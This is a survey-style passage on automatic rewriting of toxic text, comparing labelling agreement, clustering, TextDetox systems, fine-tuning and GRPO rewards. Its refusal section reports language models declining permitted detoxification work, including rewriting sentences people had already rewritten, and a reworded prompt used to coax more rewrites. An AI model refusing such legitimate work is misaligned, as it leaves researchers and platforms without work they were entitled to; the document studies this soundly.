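### How well people and models agree on the type

A label can also be wrong, and people often disagree about which is right. Fuchs and colleagues had three game researchers label a sample of Twitch messages. On the 50 messages that Microsoft's Phi-4 had flagged as toxic, the average kappa for the eight subclasses was only 0.32 between two researchers and 0.42 between a researcher and the model. For the simpler question of whether a message was toxic, the figures were 0.55 and 0.53.

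In 30.6% of the disagreements, Phi-4 chose "bullying" where the person chose "profanity". Confusing them can mislead a rewriter, because the two often need different edits. However, across about 20 million messages, Phi-4 gave a second label to 95.8% of those it considered toxic, and 43% combined bullying with profanity. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about which label to put first, and a pipeline can avoid that problem by passing on both labels.

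People agree more when a category depends on particular words. In *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026), four annotators labelled 158 segments of Punjabi songs, with a kappa of 0.84 for profanity, 0.67 for misogyny and 0.64 for violence. *Fine-grained Verbal Attack Detection via a Hierarchical Divide-and-Conquer Framework* (2026) reports a higher average kappa, 0.87, between GPT-4's labels and human ones on 200 texts. But that average includes the easier question of whether a text is an attack at all, and the human labels were the consensus of five annotators, which doesn't show their individual disagreements.

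Kalhor and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether reasoning helps predict the type of toxicity. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and the "Thinking" version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, with their respective non-reasoning counterparts, DeepSeek-V3 and the "Instruct" version of Qwen3-30B. The table gives F1 scores. The broad category is offensive language, hate speech, dangerous speech or harmless.

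| Label | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3 Thinking | Qwen3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad category | 0.750 | 0.685 | 0.664 | 0.480 |
| Targeted group | 0.601 | 0.583 | 0.427 | 0.430 |
| Tactic | 0.689 | 0.758 | 0.685 | 0.605 |
| Severity | 0.321 | 0.439 | 0.279 | 0.299 |

Both reasoning models were better than their non-reasoning counterparts at predicting the broad category and worse at predicting severity. For the tactic, which is closest to what a rewriter needs to know, reasoning helped in one pair but not the other. In both pairs, the reasoning model was better at recognising rarely attacked groups. When every group counts equally, R1 scored 0.417 for the target and V3 scored 0.229.

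All four models received a prompt to work through the labels step by step, so the comparison is between models trained to reason and models given only chain-of-thought prompting. Another model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, produced the reference labels. On a sample of 100 texts, its labels agreed well with labels settled by people, with an F1 of 0.94 for the targeted group and 0.90 for the tactic.

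Kalhor and colleagues also asked each model to rate severity directly, without intermediate steps such as identifying the target and the tactic. Including the steps brought all eight models closer to the reference order of severity. V3's weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more than small ones, rose from 0.336 to 0.736. But Gemini had produced the reference severities by following the same steps, so the comparison favours models that also follow them. The steps improved F1 for only five of the eight models. The three that did worse included o3 and Qwen3 Thinking, which already reason before answering.

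### Clustering descriptions of toxic sentences

In the taxonomies so far, people chose the categories in advance. Dementieva, Babakov and their colleagues derived the categories from the data and then used them to guide rewriting. Their method has four steps.

First, the researchers prompt GPT-4 to describe a toxic sentence's toxicity level (low, medium or high), tone, language style, implied sentiment, context, negative words and apparent intent. GPT-4 must choose the tone, style and sentiment from a fixed list of keywords, which the researchers compiled from its earlier free-form answers. It described "You made a mistake you ass" as highly toxic, aggressive, insulting and hostile, and "Holy shit i thought that was a joke" as medium in toxicity, casual, informal and surprised.

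Native speakers and experts who reviewed the descriptions agreed with them in 98% of cases. This is far above the agreement on Twitch, but the reviewers were checking GPT-4's answers, and accepting a plausible description is easier than arriving at the same one independently.

Second, a program turns each description into a list of zeros and ones, with a 1 for every keyword that applies (a one-hot encoding). The squared distance between two descriptions is then the number of keywords that apply to one but not the other.

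Third, an algorithm called k-means sorts the descriptions for each language into k groups. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns every description to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of the descriptions assigned to it, and repeats until the groups stop changing. In this way it tries to minimise

Σⱼ Σ_{x in group j} ‖x − μⱼ‖²

where x is a description and μⱼ is the centre of group j. After some experiments, the researchers settled on three groups. For English, they summarised them and the edits they call for as follows:

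- Cluster 0 is offensive, hostile and vulgar. Removing the profanity is usually enough.
- Cluster 1 is condescending, derogatory and sometimes biased by gender or race. It needs more rephrasing.
- Cluster 2 is informal, casual and playful. It needs a slight adjustment, such as a polite expression in place of the toxic part.

Fourth, GPT-4 describes each new sentence, and the system finds the matching cluster and adds it to the rewriting prompt with an example.

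The published prompt makes less use of the clusters than this suggests. It describes all three and states which one the sentence belongs to, but the instruction is the same for every cluster, which is to make the sentence neutral, informal or casual without changing its meaning. Only the example can show the model an edit specific to the cluster. The example printed for cluster 0 is a sneer about "knuckleheads", and its rewrite recasts the whole sentence, although the prescribed edit for that cluster is to remove profanity.

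Dementieva and colleagues compared this method with a prompt that gave GPT-4 two worked examples but no cluster. Averaged over nine languages, J was 0.331 with clusters and 0.324 without. Deleting every word on a list of offensive terms scored 0.302, and the human rewrites scored only 0.608. These scores are much lower than those from TextDetox 2025 because fluency here meant overlap with the human rewrite.

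The average gain is small, but the effect varied widely by language. The cluster prompt was better in seven languages, raising J from 0.270 to 0.339 in Arabic and from 0.194 to 0.251 in Hindi. J fell from 0.205 to 0.166 in Amharic and from 0.475 to 0.326 in English. Without English, the average gain would be 0.026.

Of the three components of J in English, non-toxicity rose from 0.807 to 0.985, while similarity fell from 0.865 to 0.682 and fluency from 0.661 to 0.454. Non-toxicity rose and similarity fell in all nine languages. If the clusters had helped GPT-4 choose the right edit for each sentence, vulgar but otherwise harmless sentences should have kept most of their wording. The new prompt seems instead to have made GPT-4 rewrite everything more heavily. That helped where the plain prompt had left too much abuse, but made the results worse in English, where the plain prompt had mostly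 been adequate. The two prompts also differ in their examples and in the instruction to sound neutral, so the clusters may not have caused the change at all.

### The Team cake system

For TextDetox 2025, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, for the whole procedure. Their system, entered under the user name d1n910 and described in *Team cake at TextDetox CLEF 2025/Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025*, sends the model three requests. The first uses the same prompt as before to describe the sentence. The second replaces k-means by giving R1 the description and one-line summaries of the three clusters and asking it to pick a cluster. Peng and colleagues argue that a language model can recognise connections in meaning between features that k-means would miss. The third request asks for the rewrite, given the toxicity level and the cluster.

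The rewriting prompt repeats the earlier instruction almost word for word, but without an example. Nothing in it shows how the edit should differ between clusters, so R1 has to infer what "more Condescending, Derogatory and Hostile" implies for the rewrite. A reasoning model might be able to do that, so the system is an interesting test.

The table gives the J scores from the organisers' overview. The baseline is GPT-4 with a basic prompt and no step to predict the type of toxicity. The automatic scores come from the measures described earlier, and the other scores come from an LLM judge, a language model that scores rewrites in place of human raters.

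| System | Nine languages, automatic | Nine languages, LLM judge | Six new languages, automatic | Six new languages, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team cake | 0.604 | 0.742 | 0.575 | 0.674 |
| GPT-4 baseline | 0.637 | 0.715 | 0.579 | 0.662 |
| Human rewrites | 0.854 | 0.822 | 0.847 | 0.783 |
| Unchanged input | 0.475 | 0.432 | 0.482 | 0.429 |

Team cake was behind GPT-4 on the automatic measures and ahead of it according to the judge, with almost no difference on the new languages. Among the 14 teams in the organisers' tables, it came 13th on the nine languages by automatic score and ninth according to the judge. On the six new languages it was ninth and seventh. (Peng and colleagues report second place behind the human rewrites, but their table leaves out the other teams, and it gives the human rewrites an average of 0.828 where the organisers have 0.783.)

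English was again a weak point. On the automatic measures, Team cake scored 0.632 in English and GPT-4 scored 0.708. The judge gave them 0.805 and 0.858. The cluster prompt had also done badly in English with GPT-4, so the shared wording may be part of the cause.

We can't tell from these scores whether predicting the type helped. Team cake's system differs from the baseline in its model, prompt and number of requests, and Peng and colleagues don't report a run without the type step or one with another model in place of R1. A reasoning model might have scored as well or better with one plain prompt.

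A proper test would keep the model, instruction and examples fixed and vary only the label, which would be correct, absent, or swapped at random with another sentence's label. If the random labels worked as well as the correct ones, the rewriter would not be using the information in them.

### Whether different texts need different edits

Type labels can help only if the best edit varies with the kind of text. Park (2026), in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, prompted Qwen2.5-7B to rewrite 60 English texts in two ways, once changing only the harmful words marked in the prompt and once with freedom to rewrite the whole sentence. Thirty-one people compared each pair without knowing which was which.

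Half of the texts were "strong", which included hate speech, and half were "mild", which included merely offensive language. Among the strong texts, more people preferred the local edit in 14 cases and the free rewrite in 13. Among the mild texts, more people preferred the local edit in one case and the free rewrite in 26. The remaining six texts had no clear preference. People who chose local edits mostly did so because the free rewrite changed too much. Those who chose free rewrites most often said that the local edit had left too much harm.

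This is fairly good evidence that the preferred edit depends on the text, but it also shows that guessing which edit suits which text is risky. The free rewrite won almost every time on mild texts, although the recipe for cluster 2 assumes they need the smaller change. Park advises against using the result to route messages. The two groups are rough and unvalidated, half the texts were written or curated for the study, and all the rewrites came from one small model.

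GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini judged the same 60 pairs and preferred free rewriting overall, but their preferences barely differed between the groups. An evaluation that relies on such judges could therefore miss a benefit from type labels that people would notice.

Evidence from related tasks is more encouraging but less direct. In *DAPI*, Cho, Kim and Ko (2025) tried to stop a language model from producing toxic text by subtracting a direction associated with toxicity from its internal activity. Choosing among several directions, one for each category, removed kinds of toxicity that a single general direction missed. However, the model writes from scratch in this task, so there is no original message to preserve.

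Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, rewrote chatbot replies that a filter had flagged, choosing the rewriting instructions by the user's predicted intent and the area of harm, such as violence or self-harm. The final replies were about as useful and safe when small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity did this routing as when a full language model did it. This suggests that a type predictor need not be a large model or reason at length. Some rewrites on sensitive subjects left out information about where to find support, so a self-harm label might have to trigger instructions to add this information as well as soften the language.

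A system can also vary the edit without predicting a type. Wang has a small model rewrite every text in three ways: a minimal edit, a change of tone and a broader paraphrase. The critics described earlier then score the three rewrites, and the system keeps the best. On 100 English sentences, this method scored 0.589 on a joint measure based on a list of toxic words, overlap with the human rewrite and simple fluency checks. The change of tone, which was the best single kind of edit, scored 0.539 on its own.

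The system kept the minimal edit in 56.9% of cases, the change of tone in 35.9% and the paraphrase in 7.2%. Yet the minimal edit scored lowest of the three when applied to every sentence. It seems to work well for many sentences and badly for the rest, in which case a good type label would help. Some of the gain may come from having three candidates to choose from, and the result applies to explicit toxicity, since all the sentences contained words from a list of harmful terms. But comparing finished rewrites has an advantage over predicting a type, because it can reveal that deleting a word has broken the sentence, which a label such as "profanity" could not show in advance.

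## Rewriting the text

A rewriter can fail by changing too little or by changing too much. One sentence in the training data of Rykov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2024), in *SmurfCat at PAN 2024 TextDetox*, leaves room for both mistakes: "again, give me the name of the store or fuck off, liar." It could become:

- "Again, give me the name of the store or go away, liar." This changes too little, because the insult remains.
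- "Could you tell me the name of the store?" This changes too much. It loses the ultimatum, the earlier request and the accusation of lying.
- "Again, give me the name of the store or leave me alone. I don't believe you." This is about right.

Even the last version depends on judging "liar" to be an accusation that the writer could make politely. Someone who reads the word as plain abuse would drop it. The preferred rewrite in Rykov and colleagues' data leaves it out and ends at "or go away".

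### Deleting listed words

The simplest rewriter deletes every word in the message that appears on a list of offensive words. It needs no training data and never adds words. But it often breaks the sentence. Deleting "fuck" and "liar" from the example leaves "give me the name of the store or off".

Dementieva and colleagues included deletion as a baseline in TextDetox 2025, with lists ranging from 133 entries for Hindi to 141,000 for Russian. On the nine languages with training pairs, it scored a J of 0.536, compared with 0.475 for copying the input. The gain was largest in Ukrainian, from 0.442 to 0.581. In Amharic, deletion and copying both scored 0.461, probably because the list of 245 entries seldom matched anything.

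Hostile text that contains no listed word passes through unchanged. The organisers told the people who wrote the newer reference rewrites to delete text only when they could find no neutral way to rephrase it.

### Masking and refilling

Other systems find the offensive words and replace them. MaRCo, from *Detoxifying Text with MARCO* (Hallinan, Liu and colleagues, 2022), does this without a list of offensive words or pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences. It uses BART, a language model that can fill in missing words, and two copies of BART, one fine-tuned on a million non-toxic comments (the "expert") and the other on 100,000 toxic ones (the "anti-expert").

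MaRCo first hides each token in turn and has both copies predict what belongs there. If their predictions differ by much more than is usual for that sentence, it masks the token as possibly toxic. It then writes a new sentence one token at a time, scoring each possible next token as

base + α₁ × expert − α₂ × anti-expert

where α₁ and α₂ set the strength of the two copies. The base model sees the original sentence and tends to repeat it, while the copies see the masked version and steer it away from toxic choices. A masked word can therefore return if the copies don't disagree enough about it.

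This method can catch words that no list of swear words would contain, but its rewrites can misrepresent the writer's message even when they keep nearly every word. In "Ugh, I hate living here. There's so many black people around", MaRCo removed "black", which turned a racist complaint into a complaint about crowds that the writer never made. It also changed "Just talk like a white person" to "Just talk like a good person".

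On 298 quotations from a blog about microaggressions, MaRCo lowered the average Perspective score from 0.272 to 0.141. CondBERT, an older system that picks the words to replace by their weights in a toxicity classifier, lowered it to 0.148. These scores are only weak evidence, since Perspective barely detected the toxicity of the originals. Across three datasets, human judges picked MaRCo's version as less toxic 2.2 times as often as they picked CondBERT's. They did not compare how well the versions kept the meaning.

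*Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar contrast to a prompted language model. A small model fine-tuned on hate speech runs alongside the rewriter. At each step, the system lowers the scores of the tokens that the toxic model favours most, and it intervenes more strongly when the two models' predictions differ more. The method is used to clean training text for other language models, so no author has to recognise their own message in the result.

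### Training on pairs

A sequence-to-sequence model takes a whole toxic sentence and generates a new one, after training on a parallel corpus of toxic sentences and human-written non-toxic versions. Rykov and colleagues built mT0-XL-detox-ORPO, a model of this kind, for the 2024 competition. It has 3.7 billion parameters and covers nine languages.

Most of these languages had only 400 human-written pairs, so Rykov and colleagues machine-translated 19,700 English pairs into the other eight. Translation often made toxic sentences neutral and neutral ones toxic. They kept a pair only if the translation preserved its meaning and a classifier still rated one sentence clearly toxic and the other clearly not, which left about a quarter of the translations. Together with the human-written pairs, these made 74,900 training examples.

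They then trained the model further with Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO). The model produced several rewrites of each toxic sentence, and they scored each one automatically by multiplying its similarity to the original by its non-toxicity. ORPO raised the odds of the best-scoring rewrite relative to the others. This improved J only slightly, from 0.515 to 0.523.

Some of the preferred rewrites contain mistakes that the score did not reflect. For "hopefully turks are not dumb enough to hand it to him", the preferred version drops "hopefully", which turns a hope into a statement of fact. Another changes someone's name from Nat to Nate.

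Human raters gave the finished system a joint score of 0.74 in 2024, compared with 0.85 for human rewrites. The organisers of TextDetox 2025 used it as a baseline, and it scored 0.675 on the nine languages, against 0.637 for GPT-4 with a basic prompt. The system had a small advantage in this comparison because Rykov and colleagues had run the ORPO step on the toxic sentences of the 2024 test set (without the human rewrites), and the 2025 competition reused those sentences. Since ORPO added so little, this probably doesn't explain the whole lead.

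mT0 scored 0.572 and GPT-4 scored 0.579 on the six new languages, which mT0 had not seen in its detoxification training. In Hebrew and Hinglish, mT0 did worse than copying the input. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025), which led the automatic ranking, fine-tuned a larger general model, Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, and also used examples and chain-of-thought prompting. It scored 0.685 on the nine languages and 0.643 on the six new ones, where its lead over mT0 was much larger.

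The training pairs also affect how heavily a model edits. In *LLM in the Loop*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the toxic sentences in ParaDetox, then fine-tuned the same BART model separately on the human-written rewrites and the machine-written ones. Training on the machine-written rewrites made the model's output more fluent (0.91 against 0.71) but less close to the original (0.70 against 0.85). Yuan and colleagues call the two datasets comparable in quality, but a platform that wants to alter people's posts as little as possible would probably choose the human-written rewrites.

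ParaDeHate is a parallel corpus of hate speech, built with GPT-4o-mini and used to test several methods. Mask&Infill, an early system, masks toxic words and refills them. ParaGeDi paraphrases the whole sentence while a second model steers the output away from toxic wording.

| Method | Rated non-toxic | Similarity to original | Rated fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the input | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
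| Deleting listed words | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| Mask&Infill | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| CondBERT | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| ParaGeDi | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| BART fine-tuned on ParaDeHate | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

The fine-tuned BART has the best balance, but it had an advantage because it was the only model trained on ParaDeHate. The toxicity scores also overstate how many rewrites are non-toxic, since the classifier rated 31% of the unchanged hate speech non-toxic.

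A fine-tuned model can also learn to explain why a text is toxic before rewriting it, but this doesn't always improve the rewrite, at least for models of the sizes tested in *DetoxLLM*. *DetoxLLM* added ChatGPT's explanations to the training pairs. With explanations, the joint score of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 rose from 50.5 to 54.8 (out of 100) on texts from several platforms but slipped from 55.1 to 54.5 on ParaDetox. For the much smaller BART, the score on the texts from several platforms fell from 43.2 to 32.7.

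### Prompting a general model

A prompted language model needs no paired examples, only an instruction and the message. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) reports that a sufficiently trained general model can clean toxic text this way without a specialised model or classifier.

Prompted models tend to change the text too much. *GPT-DETOX* (2024) lists a failure in which "i wish i could spit my unvaccinated saliva on you and your family" became "I wish you and your family well," which reverses the message. Another prompt without examples turned a five-word insult about someone called West into a long sentence about a person with many privileges who may act entitled.

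One way to restrain the model is to tell it which words to change. In *Leveraging Comparable Toxicity Lexicons in Prompt Instructions for Multilingual Text Detoxification*, El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) checked each message against the TextDetox word lists and named the matches in the prompt. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, this raised the average J over 15 languages from 0.33 to 0.41. Similarity rose from 0.74 to 0.85, but non-toxicity fell from 0.82 to 0.74.

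El Attar and colleagues conclude that the list clarifies for the model what counts as toxic. That fits the older GPT-3.5, whose non-toxicity rose from 0.59 to 0.75. It fits GPT-4.1-mini less well, because that model left more toxicity in the text when given the list. The list may instead have led GPT-4.1-mini to edit less, changing only the listed words.

The wording of the prompts may also have contributed. The plain prompt contained only an instruction to detoxify the sentence, while the prompt with the list also contained an instruction to "keep the meaning and style similar". A fairer comparison would include that instruction in both. The benefit also varied by language, with J rising from 0.25 to 0.48 in Arabic but only from 0.52 to 0.53 in English.

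### Learning from a reward

Supervised training teaches a model to reproduce the rewrites it is shown, including their flaws. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own rewrites and is rewarded for the better ones. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) combine the two methods in *Text Detoxification* so that they need only a few toxic texts paired with human rewrites.

They began with a random 20% of the ParaDetox training data, or 2,186 pairs. They removed pairs whose two sentences differed too much in meaning, which left 2,011, and fine-tuned two open models on them, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models then practised on all the toxic sentences in the training set, without seeing the human rewrites. For a toxic sentence s and a rewrite o, the reward was

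R(s, o) = 5 × NonToxic(o) + Sim(s, o)

NonToxic is a classifier's probability that the rewrite is harmless, and Sim is the similarity between the embeddings of the two sentences. The reward contains no term for fluency.

The training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from DeepSeek's work on mathematical reasoning. For each toxic sentence, the model writes four candidates. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each candidate's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, shows how much better or worse a candidate is than the model's other attempts at the same sentence. Here is how this might work for "You realize that's stupid, don't you?", with invented scores:

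| Candidate | NonToxic | Sim | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You realize that's dumb, don't you?" | 0.20 | 0.95 | 1.95 | −1.72 |
| "You realize that's a bad idea, don't you?" | 0.90 | 0.85 | 5.35 | +0.57 |
| "Do you realize that's wrong?" | 0.95 | 0.80 | 5.55 | +0.71 |
| "Let's talk about something else." | 0.95 | 0.40 | 5.15 | +0.44 |

The algorithm then makes the tokens of candidates with a positive advantage more likely and those of candidates with a negative advantage less likely. It limits how much a single update can gain by shifting a token's probability, and it penalises the model for diverging far from the supervised model.

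In this group, even "Let's talk about something else" becomes more likely, because non-toxicity counts five times as much as similarity and one candidate was still abusive. If all four candidates were equally clean, they would differ only in similarity, and the evasive answer would get a negative advantage. The model therefore learns to remove the abuse first, then to stay close to the original once it reliably removes the abuse.

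Yu and colleagues tested the models on 671 ParaDetox sentences. All scores are out of 100.

| Rewriter | Non-toxicity | Similarity | Fluency | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 95.5 | 77.3 | 88.2 | 65.4 |
| BART released with ParaDetox | 90.3 | 85.8 | 89.0 | 67.8 |
| Llama, prompt with five examples | 66.3 | 58.6 | 96.7 | 37.5 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on all pairs | 86.1 | 83.1 | 93.1 | 65.4 |
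| Llama, small set plus GRPO | 96.0 | 82.4 | 88.4 | 69.6 |

The last model has the highest J and needed a fifth of the pairs, but its lead over the much older BART depends on the settings. Yu and colleagues tried eight other settings for the weight of non-toxicity, the strictness of the filter and the share of pairs. In seven of them, J fell below BART's 67.8.

The results on other data are more convincing. On the DetoxLLM dataset, Llama with GRPO scored 51.3, against 44.5 for Llama fine-tuned on all the ParaDetox pairs and 41.4 for BART. BART's non-toxicity fell from 90.3 on ParaDetox to 59.3 on this dataset, so it had learned to handle sentences like those in ParaDetox much better than toxic text in general. On a third dataset, Llama scored 72.7 with GRPO and 68.7 with full supervised training. Qwen also gained from GRPO on both datasets.

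The model's higher J doesn't show that people would prefer its rewrites to the human ones. The evaluation measures non-toxicity with a classifier and meaning with embeddings, much as the reward does, so training optimized the model for measures similar to those used to test it. Yu and colleagues report no human ratings. They also found that the model still handles implicit toxicity poorly, since its training data contains little of it.

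The supervised start was necessary. GRPO alone raised Llama's J from 30.2 to only 52.7, because the algorithm can reinforce good rewrites only if the model sometimes produces them. Despite GRPO's origins, these models do not reason before they answer. They are prompted to output only the revised sentence, so the gains come from training on a reward and do not show whether reasoning models rewrite better.

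### Texts with no faithful rewrite

Any harmless version of a non-detoxifiable text changes its message, so a better rewriter does not solve the problem. El Attar and colleagues point out that some obscene messages keep their toxic meaning even with the swear words replaced. A pipeline can look for such texts before rewriting them or check afterwards whether the rewrite kept the meaning.

The rewriter in *DetoxLLM* always produces a harmless sentence, even if that means changing the message. A separate classifier, fine-tuned from the small language model BERT, then compares the rewrite with the original and triggers the warning described earlier if their meanings differ.

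The researchers tested the classifier on a mix of ordinary ParaDetox pairs and sentences that the ParaDetox workers had been unable to rewrite. DetoxLLM's own model supplied the rewrites for those sentences. The classifier was right 82.7% of the time. The best detector trained on ordinary paraphrases reached 79.3%, and several did no better than chance.

However, people wrote all the rewrites in one half of the test and a model wrote all the rewrites in the other, so the classifier could have scored well partly by recognising the model's style. Mixing human and machine rewrites in both halves would show how well the classifier detects a change of meaning.

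To save its annotator work, the team that prepared the French data for TextDetox 2025 first prompted Llama-3.1-70B to judge whether each sentence could lose its toxicity without a drastic change in content. The model rejected about half of the Reddit sentences with a Perspective score of at least 75 out of 100, and 22% of those scoring between 50 and 75. The annotator worked only on sentences that had passed, so nobody knows how many of the rejected ones a person could have rewritten.

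If the model's judgments are roughly right, rewriting is least useful for the messages that most need moderation. A platform still has to remove these messages, ask the writers to reconsider or send them to a human moderator. For the rest, El Attar and colleagues recommend offering rewrites as suggestions rather than enforcing them automatically.

### Refusals

A language model may also decline to rewrite toxic text because its safety training makes it avoid such material. GPT-4o-mini at first produced no rewrite for 4,103 (34%) of the 11,905 hate speech samples that Yuan and colleagues gave it. They tried again with a longer prompt, describing the task as promoting respectful communication and warning that any personal comment would "destroy the translation system". This produced another 474 rewrites and left 3,629 samples without one.

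Yuan and colleagues dropped the remaining samples as possibly meaningless or beyond repair, and compared this to ParaDetox workers giving up on a sentence. But a model's refusal is poor evidence that no faithful rewrite exists. Yu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 671 sentences that people had already rewritten, and it refused 278 of them when given only an instruction and 213 when the prompt included five examples.

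Some of the samples that GPT-4o-mini did rewrite were also unsuitable. One writer complained that Donald Trump had called the politician Maxine Waters unintelligent but had forgotten to add several racist and sexist insults, which the writer supplied. In the rewrite, Trump "did not include additional negative descriptors", which hides that the writer wanted him to. A pipeline therefore still needs to check whether a text can be detoxified, even when the model would rewrite it.

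Refusals can also distort an evaluation. "I'm sorry, but I cannot fulfill this request" contains no toxicity, so a classifier counts it as a success. In the *DetoxLLM* tests, 98% of the outputs of LLaMA-2's chat version were non-toxic, but their similarity to the originals averaged only 20% because the model often refused. Yu and colleagues count every refusal as a failed rewrite in their results, but their reward has no such rule, so a refusal would still get most of the available points. This may be partly why Llama still refused 99 of the 671 sentences after GRPO without the supervised start.

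These refusal rates come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and newer models may refuse more or less often. Whatever the rate, a pipeline needs to recognise a refusal and try another prompt or model, or it might publish the refusal message under the author's name.

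## Whether reasoning models rewrite toxic text better

A developer can add reasoning to the rewriter by using a reasoning model or chain-of-thought prompting, but results for one don't carry over to the other.

It isn't obvious that either should help. A model that first works out what the author means might keep the accusation in "liar", from the message about the store, but word it civilly. But it might then rewrite its own summary instead of the message, and lose inoffensive wording.

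### o3-mini and GPT-4 with the same prompt

For TextDetox 2025, Dementieva and colleagues gave several OpenAI models the same basic prompt, without examples. One of them, o3-mini, reasons before it answers, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o do not. GPT-4 scored higher than o3-mini in both the automatic and the LLM-judge evaluations. On the nine languages with training pairs, the automatic J was 0.637 for GPT-4 and 0.562 for o3-mini, and the LLM-judge scores were 0.715 and 0.676. On the six new languages, the automatic scores were 0.579 for GPT-4 and 0.484 for o3-mini, and the LLM-judge scores were 0.662 and 0.559.

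The automatic measures put o3-mini behind GPT-4 in all 15 languages. The three parts of J, averaged over the nine languages, show where it lost ground:

| Rewriter | Non-toxicity | Similarity | Fluency | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.637 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.562 |
| Human rewrites | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.854 |

o3-mini removed more of the toxicity and kept less of the message. Its similarity was lower than GPT-4's in every language, and its non-toxicity was higher in 12 of the 15. The DeepSeek-R1 system that Peng and colleagues entered also had cleaner rewrites than GPT-4 on average and less similar ones.

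The gap between GPT-4 and o3-mini is weak evidence that reasoning models edit too heavily, because the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4o is about as large and neither of those models reasons. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* lists GPT-4o's automatic scores as 0.560 on the nine languages and 0.535 on the six new ones. On the nine languages, GPT-4 differs from GPT-4o by 0.077 and from o3-mini by 0.075. o3-mini did better than GPT-4o in seven languages and worse in eight, so a test of only those two models would have suggested that reasoning made little difference.

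Size is another possible explanation. OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models, but it sold o3-mini as a small, cheap model, whereas GPT-4 had been its flagship. A small model can store less knowledge about languages that are rare in its training data.

### English and Tatar

The judge's scores for individual languages fit that explanation fairly well. In English, the order reversed, with o3-mini scoring 0.893 and GPT-4 0.858. No system scored higher than o3-mini in English, and the human rewrites scored 0.846. In Tatar, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia, GPT-4 scored 0.438 and o3-mini scored 0.209, which was lower than the 0.421 for copying the toxic input unchanged.

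Most of the difference in both languages comes from the judge's scores for preserving meaning. o3-mini scored 0.995 in English and 0.293 in Tatar, compared with 0.963 and 0.672 for GPT-4. o3-mini's Tatar rewrites were almost free of toxicity, at 0.951, but the judge found that most of them no longer meant the same as the original. A weak command of Tatar is a more likely cause than reasoning itself, which should have made the model lose the meaning in English too.

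Language coverage can't fully explain o3-mini's lower scores, because it also trailed GPT-4 in German (0.747 against 0.807) and Russian (0.711 against 0.778), which are well represented in most training data. The English result is also less certain than it looks, because the judge scored only 100 texts per language and the two models differed on meaning by about three texts.

### How the scoring treats a free rewrite

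The automatic measures give higher scores to rewrites that resemble the human one. The similarity score is a weighted average of closeness to the original (0.4) and closeness to the human rewrite (0.6). A model built to evaluate translations scores fluency, also using the human rewrite as a reference. Any rewrite rated less toxic than the human one gets the maximum non-toxicity score.

Suppose the original is "You realize that's stupid, don't you?" and the human rewrite is "Do you realize that's wrong?" Here is how two clean and equally fluent candidates might score, with invented similarities:

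- "You realize that's wrong, don't you?" has a similarity of 0.90 to the original and 0.85 to the human rewrite, so its mark is 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.87.
- "Surely you can see that this won't work" has similarities of 0.65 and 0.60, so its mark is 0.62.

If both candidates get full marks for non-toxicity and 0.9 for fluency, the first has a J score of 0.78 and the second 0.56, though many readers would accept either. If reasoning leads a model to write a new sentence where another model would replace one word, its automatic J score will fall even when the new sentence keeps the meaning.

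The judge provides a partial check on the reference-based scores, because it assesses meaning by comparing the rewrite with the original text rather than the human version. On the nine languages, the gap between GPT-4 and o3-mini shrinks from 0.075 on the automatic measures to 0.039 under the judge. On the six new languages, it stays at about 0.1. The judge also rated o3-mini worse than GPT-4 at keeping the meaning in 13 of the 15 languages, all except English and Chinese. The reference-based scoring may therefore explain part of o3-mini's deficit, but o3-mini did lose more of the message in most languages.

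### Keeping the anger in Chinese messages

The meaning of a message includes its mood, which the TextDetox scores don't measure separately. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer who uses abusive words to complain about a slow delivery. A filter might block the complaint. A very polite rewrite would get through but could leave the customer service agent unaware that the customer is angry. The best rewrite removes the abuse but still shows the agent that the customer is angry.

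Their dataset, ToxiRewriteCN, contains 1,556 toxic Chinese texts with human-approved rewrites and the toxic words marked. It covers five kinds of toxicity:

- 819 ordinary sentences;
- 615 single-turn dialogues;
- 49 sentences in which an emoji carries the insult;
- 39 in which the writer has replaced an offensive word with one that sounds the same, a common way around filters;
- 34 dialogues with several turns.

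The researchers excluded hate speech and personal attacks as unsuitable for rewriting, so the test covers mild abuse only.

They tested 17 models with one standard prompt and measured toxicity removal, fluency, content similarity and tone. For toxicity, they report the share of marked words removed and the share of sentences that a classifier rated non-toxic. These can differ because a model that replaces an insult with a milder one removes the marked word but leaves the sentence hostile.

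The reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 removed the most marked words, with 98.30% and 97.55%. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, was only a tenth of a point behind R1 and removed more than two other reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. On whole sentences, GPT-4o scored highest with 88.24%, compared with 80.85% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

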